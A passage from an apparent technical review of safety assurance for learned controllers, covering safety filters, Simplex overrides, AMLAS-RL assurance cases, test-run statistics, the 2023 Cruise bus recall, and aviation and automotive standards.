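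The network needs no retraining, and Fawn and Scheutz describe the result as provably safe. Their proof concerns a continuous function, but the implementation uses a grid and approximate gradients. They show a working simulation but report no success rates or comparisons. Their version of STL excludes "or" and nested time operators, and each condition can compare only one position coordinate with a constant, so it cannot express the cruise control's safe distance, which depends on speed. A new restriction that applies only briefly may end before the program has computed V.

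### Training with and without the override

With a filter in place, the car no longer always does what the network commands, so the network is in effect controlling a different plant. If the network has learned to follow at 44 m and the filter enforces a minimum of 45 m, the network will keep commanding the car to close the gap and the filter will keep overriding it. This can cause rapid changes of command, known as chattering.

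Training the network with the filter in place avoids this mismatch, but the network can come to rely on the filter. A cruise-control network could learn to command an acceleration of 2 m/s² all the time, because the filter would turn this into smooth driving at the safe distance. The car would then crash if it ran without the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared the two approaches on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted area. They used a predictive filter. When training with it, they also started every flight from a safe state and subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the square of each correction. The table gives the average return, out of a maximum of 250:

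| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for each violation | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

Adding the filter to networks trained without it reduced their performance somewhat, and networks trained with the filter and a small penalty became useless once the filter was removed. A penalty of 10 largely prevented this dependence on the filter and barely reduced performance. But without the filter, all the networks sometimes broke the limits, including those with high returns.

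The network trained with the filter did only slightly better than the best network trained without it (214 against 210), and results varied by about 14 between runs. The filter's clearer advantages were smoother commands than in training without any penalty, and violations in only 0.2 per cent of training steps instead of 67 to 83 per cent. But each training step took about five times as long.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 networks to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with several kinds of override and ten random seeds per setting. The pendulum networks in their main comparison worked equally well with and without the override. In two-dimensional docking, networks trained with a Simplex override succeeded in 92 per cent of tests with it and 34 per cent without it. When training included a small penalty for each intervention, these figures were 73 and 46 per cent. In three dimensions,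 the networks trained with this penalty didn't depend on the override. Whether networks came to depend on the override also varied with the random seed.

Training without an override and penalising violations worked best in their experiments. They judged the networks by performance without the override, whereas Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assumed that the filter would stay on, so the drone results don't necessarily contradict theirs. If the filter will stay on, engineers have good reason to train with it. If it might be switched off or fail, they should also test the network alone.

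*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found that, for a simulated running robot, a larger penalty for interventions made the trained controller safer but lowered its return. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the override from both training and operation on three simulated systems, and control became worse on two of them, the cart with a pole and the quadrotor. Because both changed at once, this doesn't show whether the override helped during training or during operation.

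In theory, training behind a filter need not reduce performance. Oh and colleagues prove this for a "perfect" filter, which prevents every violation and leaves every safe command unchanged. Such a filter never alters the best safe controller's commands, so that controller is still available during training, and no filtered controller can do better because all of them are safe. In their experiments on a standard set of simulated safety tasks, training caused no violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered networks.

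The cruise-control filter with the factor 0.5 isn't perfect in this sense. At a gap of 48 m behind a car driving at 20 m/s, it blocks zero acceleration, although full braking a moment later would still be enough. A network trained with this filter in place may therefore have to drive more cautiously than the specification requires.

### Tests on real machines

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a small drone indoors, with five flights for each network and the filter always on. The average return, out of 375, was 264 for a network trained without a filter or penalty, 312 for one trained with a penalty for violations, and 316 for the best one trained with the filter. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the filter in training.

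In 2026, Nesti and colleagues tested their Simplex design on a pendulum and a small rover. When someone pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control and the monitor switched to the fallback, which restored the balance. The network had to deliver a command every 4 ms, and the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 ms.

The rover drove along a corridor about 20 m long. Its monitor lowered the speed limit in two stages as an obstacle came closer, then stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the 0.1 s it takes to get a new laser measurement. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only 2 m wide. They recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but they report too few runs to estimate how often either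 would occur.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to reach the far end of a small field while an opponent tried to stop them. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing strategy with the filter on, and left the filter on during games. In simulation, this method won more often than eight other safe reinforcement learning methods. It also worked against a human opponent on a real field. The researchers also extended the proof for perfect filters to games in which both players choose only safe moves, but a learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

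These laboratory tests show that the monitors can work with real sensors and computing delays. The tests are much less demanding than road or flight trials, where the system must handle traffic, weather and worn parts.

### Guarding the system without aligning the network

All these designs leave the network's objective unchanged, so a network that has learned to follow at 44 m will do so again as soon as the filter fails. An, Stankovic and Ma (2026) argue in *LOGIC-DIFF* that correcting a network's forecast of sensor data afterwards can enforce some limits on it, but can't reliably recover information that the network lost because its inputs were corrupted. In the cruise control, if the filter relies on the same detector as the network and that detector misses the lead car, the filter won't intervene. Nesti and colleagues reduced this risk by basing the rover's monitor on laser measurements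 alone, without the camera.

The reply is that the specification concerns the whole system. The STL formula for the cruise control limits the gap and the speed, and the car satisfies it whether the network or the filter keeps the car within those limits. This is a good answer for the requirements that the filter enforces, as long as the filter's assumptions about the plant and the sensors hold. But the filter in the example doesn't enforce the five-second recovery rule or improve comfort.

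The network's behaviour also matters when the filter's assumptions are wrong. If the brakes are weaker than the filter was designed for, a network that normally follows at 60 m leaves some room for this error, unlike one that constantly drives at the filter's limit. Engineers should therefore record how often the filter intervenes and by how much. A network that the filter has to correct on every drive has probably learned the wrong objective, even if the car has never violated its specification.

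## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

By this stage, engineers have several kinds of results, such as a satisfaction rate from one simulator, a proof for one model of the car and a log of the filter's interventions. Safety engineers usually ask an assessor who did not build the system to decide whether these results justify putting the car on the road, and the assessor asks for an assurance case.

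### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case, or safety case if it concerns safety, starts from a claim about the system in stated operating conditions. An argument breaks the claim down into smaller ones and explains why they are enough together. Each of the smallest claims needs evidence. For the cruise control, the top claim could be that the car keeps the safe distance, and part of the case could look like this:

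| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The safe distance is long enough | hazard analysis and braking calculations | a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s² |
| The network's commands stay within the safe envelope | a proof about the network | rounding errors |
| The car responds as the proof assumes | brake measurements on many cars | worn brakes |
| The measured gap is within 1 m of the true one | detector tests on realistic sequences | a missed car |
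| The filter replaces unsafe commands in time | a proof and timing measurements | a sensor fault that also affects the filter |

No row deals with cars that cut in, so the top claim doesn't follow from the five claims, even if the evidence for each is flawless. An assessor therefore has to check both the quality of the evidence and whether the argument is missing any steps.

### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

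AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building such a case when the component learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Each of the six stages in AMLAS-RL produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and if any stage fails, the engineers may have to return to an earlier one.

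The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight zones that could damage its cargo. All the positions are random.

**Stage 1** sets the scope and the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal with energy left in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. The collision limit exists because recovering a damaged vehicle puts people at risk. AMLAS assumes that these requirements are right, so the rest of the safety case must show that they are.

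**Stage 2** translates them into requirements for the learned component. For an object detector, these could be limits on missed objects and false alarms. Here the network fully controls the vehicle, so the requirements stay the same. The engineers also warn whoever designs the reward that the limits on unsafe zones and collisions conflict with reaching the goal.

**Stage 3** concerns data. In supervised learning, the data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reinforcement learner gets its data from a simulator, so the simulator must have the same sensors as the real vehicle, realistic dynamics and the full range of operating conditions. Training must also revisit situations often enough. The stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it during development, so they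 can't tune the network to its tests.

In **Stage 4**, the developers train the controller and log every design choice. They use DDPG, the algorithm from the MathWorks demonstration. The reward is progress towards the goal, minus 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. They then run 1,000 random trials.

In **Stage 5**, the separate team carries out verification. It runs 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle starts close to the obstacle. It also uses 5,000 further runs to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, and calculates the same quantities with a model checker.

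| | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | at least 60% | at most 20 in a mission | at most 10% |
| Developers' trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Random verification trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Probabilistic model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but misses the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend going back to stage 3.

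Stage 6 integrates the network into the full system and logs its failures. For a reinforcement learner, the log has to record sequences of states, since there may be no single command that explains a failure. Integration can also reveal unwanted behavior that the reward permits, such as a vehicle always driving in reverse, which could be bad for the cargo. The example vehicle did not reach this stage.

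### What an assessor could object to

The case is a demonstration of the method, and its results support less than the table suggests. None of the random trials shows that the vehicle meets the second requirement, because the requirement limits the time in unsafe zones for every mission and the tests report only an average. If four out of five missions spend 10 steps there and the other spends 40, the average is 16, but one mission in five exceeds the limit.

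The results for reaching the goal are too close to the 60 per cent limit to show whether the vehicle meets it. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58 per cent would reach 60.2 per cent or more in about 8 per cent of such 1,000-trial tests. The team would need about 40,000 trials to conclude from a measured 60.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at least 60 per cent. The apparent failure near the obstacle is equally uncertain, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 60 per cent from these starts would score 57.6 per cent or less about a quarter of the time. The evidence that the vehicle meets the collision limit is stronger, at least for random starts.

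The formulas also contain errors. The article defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, then uses the model checker to confirm that state 2 has a probability of at least 0.6 and state 3 of at most 0.1. As written, this requires the vehicle to crash in most of its missions. The reward formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, so it would give the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The results suggest that the software was right and only the printed formulas are wrong, but an assessor would have to check, since the formulas are part of the evidence.

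### How many passing runs are enough

If a system fails in a share p of its runs, the probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out a failure rate with 95 per cent confidence once this probability falls to 0.05, which for small p takes about 3/p runs. After 100 passes, the failure rate may therefore still be 3 per cent. For the cruise control's 50-second runs, the numbers are:

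| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed if all pass | Runs needed if one fails | Driving time if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 100 | 160 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 42 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 4.8 years |

One failure in a million runs is less strict than it sounds, because an hour of driving contains 72 runs. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would violate the specification about once every two weeks.

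The calculation assumes that the runs are independent samples of the driving the claim covers. A hundred consecutive segments of one motorway trip share the same weather, road and traffic, so they are equivalent to far fewer than a hundred independent runs. The runs also have to use the same version of the network, so the count restarts after retraining.

Three million runs are practical in a simulator, at least for a small network and a simple plant. But they establish a failure rate only for the simulated car in simulated traffic. To apply that rate to the road, the engineers need separate evidence that the simulator reproduces the dangerous situations accurately and about as often as they really occur.

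### Why runs chosen by a search don't count

The formula doesn't apply to runs from a falsification search, because they are not independent samples of normal driving. In the falsification example, the score was exactly 3 for almost every braking rate up to about 1.9 m/s². A search that stayed in this region could produce 1,000 passing runs, and the formula would put the failure rate at no more than 0.3 per cent. But all the runs would be nearly the same test, and none would show that the car gets too close when the lead car brakes at 2.5 m/s² for four seconds.

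Search results can also overstate the risk. If a search finds violations in 30 of 100 runs, the car may fail in fewer than 30 per cent of drives, because the search targets conditions likely to cause violations. A counterexample refutes the claim that the car never gets too close, but not the claim that this happens less than once in a million runs.

Engineers can test mostly dangerous situations and still calculate an overall failure rate if they sample at random within each kind of situation and know how often each kind occurs. Suppose the lead car brakes hard in 1 run out of 1,000, and the controller fails in 1 per cent of random hard-braking tests. Hard braking therefore adds 1 failure per 100,000 runs to the overall rate. Imrie and colleagues could have used their 250 trials near the obstacle in this way, but they don't report how often the vehicle would start there.

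### What tests, proofs and guards leave to each other

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn against combining such different kinds of evidence into a single confidence score. Each kind depends on assumptions that another has to check:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | What can cover this |
|---|---|---|---|
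| Random tests | a bound on the failure rate in the tested conditions | rare failures and untested conditions | searches, proofs and guards |
| Search | that a violation exists, if it finds one | how often it occurs, or whether others exist | random tests and proofs |
| Proof | that no run of the model violates the specification | whether the real plant and sensors match the model | measurements and run-time monitoring |
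| Run-time guard | that the system stays safe while the guard's assumptions hold | faulty sensors, late detection and states with no safe command | tests of the guard and a proof of the fallback |

Tests can also supply numbers that a proof cannot. A monitor may have to switch to the fallback when the detector becomes too uncertain. Engineers cannot derive the threshold for this switch from a logical formula, but they can find one by testing near known failures. Zheng and colleagues stress that this threshold remains an empirical result, even if the monitor that uses it has a formal proof.

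Dividing the work in this way can make a demanding claim supportable with much less testing. Suppose a proof covers every run in which the measured gap is within 1 m of the true gap, and a guard uses a second sensor to trigger a safe fallback when the first sensor's error exceeds that limit. If the first sensor exceeds the limit in at most 1 run out of 10,000, and the guard misses at most 1 in 100 of these cases, the system fails in at most 1 run out of a million. The first figure requires about 30,000 recorded runs without an excessive error, and the second requires about 300 staged sensor failures that the guard handles correctly. Testing the whole system directly would take three million runs.

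The saving depends on the argument, though. Each figure has 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that both hold may be only 90 per cent. The staged failures also have to resemble the real ones. If the engineers cover the camera in a dry test hall, but real failures happen in heavy rain that also affects the second sensor, the guard could miss far more than 1 in 100 failures.

### A failure that appeared in traffic

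On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise then recalled the software in 300 cars, reporting to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that it could inaccurately predict the movement of articulated vehicles, such as buses and tractor-trailers. Cruise corrected the software with an update.

Cruise explained that the car had recognised the bus as articulated. When the front section disappeared from view, the software predicted the rear section's movement from the front's expected path. The rear section slowed, and the car braked too late.

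The system requirement not to hit the vehicle ahead was obvious, and the car was able to detect the bus. However, its prediction software relied on a wrong assumption about how the two sections of an articulated bus move when one of them is hidden. Tests with ordinary buses, or with articulated ones in full view, would not have tested this assumption, however many of them the car passed. The fault was in the prediction software, not in a neural controller's choice of acceleration, but it shows why an assurance case has to remain open after deployment. A collision can disprove an assumption that the tests never covered.

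### What the rules ask for in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in describing the evidence it expects for machine learning, but much of its framework is still in draft. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, from March 2024, contains guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them (EASA, 2026). Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may not be present during the operation (EASA, 2026).

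Binding rules are being developed separately. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that, according to EASA, respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. For aircraft and cars, the Act mostly relies on each sector's laws to set such requirements (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements in September.

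EASA's conference paper also suggests questions that an authority can ask an applicant. For the aircraft sign detector in Pai's example, some of them could be:

| Question | What it means for the sign detector |
|---|---|
| What should the system not be used for? | replacing the pilots' own lookout |
| Does the evidence cover abnormal and edge cases? | low sun, rain, dirty or damaged signs |
| How does the evidence relate to the safety assessment? | the path from the fault tree to the permitted miss rate |
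| Is the expected human role realistic? | whether pilots react to an alert within 3 seconds |
| How will the operator notice that performance is getting worse? | records of signs that the crew saw but the system missed |

According to the paper, the amount of evidence should depend on the risk, including for software tools. If engineers fully and independently check a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is reliable enough. By this reasoning, a search program needs less scrutiny than a verifier if engineers reproduce the program's counterexamples in another simulator but accept the verifier's "safe" verdict as proof. But if they cite a search that found no counterexamples as evidence, they are relying on the search program too.

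EASA sets objectives but does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out. An industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is supposed to describe the development process. A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE opened a draft for comments in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, the committee's slides (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

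A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is targeted for June 2027. A company that wants to certify a flight controller trained with reinforcement learning therefore can't expect the standard's first edition to settle how to do it, and will have to agree on much of the evidence directly with the authority.

### What the standards ask for in cars

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of the three standards that matter most for cars with learned components. It covers hazards that arise without a fault. Under the standard, engineers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Cruise collision involved an unknown scenario. A search for violations is useful evidence for this purpose because it uncovers unknown scenarios, even though it doesn't give a failure rate.

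ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) from 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the learned part, the data, testing, and monitoring after release, and requires an argument connecting them. Following AMLAS-RL produces this kind of material but doesn't by itself establish that a car complies.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, so it is aimed more at driverless cars than at cruise control with an attentive driver. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it sets no pass mark for driving, such as a maximum number of collisions per million kilometres. The company must propose and defend its own measures of safety, then keep checking them in operation.

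None of these documents specifies a number of test runs or a maximum number of weights that would make a neural controller acceptable. They leave the assessor to decide based on the argument for deploying it.

### Systems that contain foundation models

Even the network in AMLAS-RL's demonstration is small, with 48 inputs and two outputs. Robots and vehicles increasingly contain foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, such as language models and the vision-language-action models described earlier. Zheng and colleagues, from universities and the self-driving software company TIER IV, set out a research agenda for such systems.

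They argue that assessors should judge the system as a whole. Information passes from sensors through the model to a description of the scene, then to a plan and a physical action, and it can get lost or distorted at every step. A high benchmark score for the model is not evidence that these steps work. The model is also too large for a safety proof to be realistic, and for open-ended tasks nobody can fully specify what a correct output would be.

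Their alternative is to restrict what the model may do. It can interpret images and propose plans, but it must pass on its results as an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, which they call a symbolic world model. Ordinary software can check this list, and developers can measure which combinations of objects and events their tests have covered. Counting the neurons that the tests activate is a poor substitute, since studies have found that activating more neurons doesn't necessarily reveal more faults. However capable the model is, a Simplex monitor lets the resulting commands reach the vehicle only while the monitor's conditions hold.

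For the cruise control, the world model could be as small as the gap, the two speeds and an error range for each. If the foundation model can't reliably classify the object ahead as a lorry or a bridge, the interface should report "unknown" instead of presenting the most likely label as fact.

They name four challenges:

- **Specifications.** Requirements are scattered across regulations, accident reports and engineers' experience. A language model can help to collect and formalise them, but it can also leave out an exception, so an independent check has to follow.
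- **The link to the physical world.** If a pedestrian is missing from the world model, every later step can be logically correct and the car can still hit him.
- **Combining evidence.** Researchers lack a general theory of how proofs, failure rates and intervention records for separate components add up to a claim about the whole system.
- **Certification over time.** Models receive updates and traffic changes, so a certificate based on one version soon becomes outdated. Each claim should list the evidence and assumptions it depends on, so that engineers know what to re-examine after a change.

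The agenda suggests starting with tasks where a program can check the result, such as translating traffic rules into test scenarios. The next steps are to combine evidence across realistic systems, then certify complete autonomous systems, and finally verify large models directly.

The proposal is sensible for systems with separate stages, and existing work supports several of its parts, but Zheng and colleagues do not test the complete framework. It is weakest on the second challenge, because the monitor relies on the same scene description that the model may have got wrong. The framework also fits poorly with vision-language-action models, which have no list of objects to inspect. Engineers would have to add one, perhaps from a separate detector, and then show that it describes the scene well enough for the monitor to act on.
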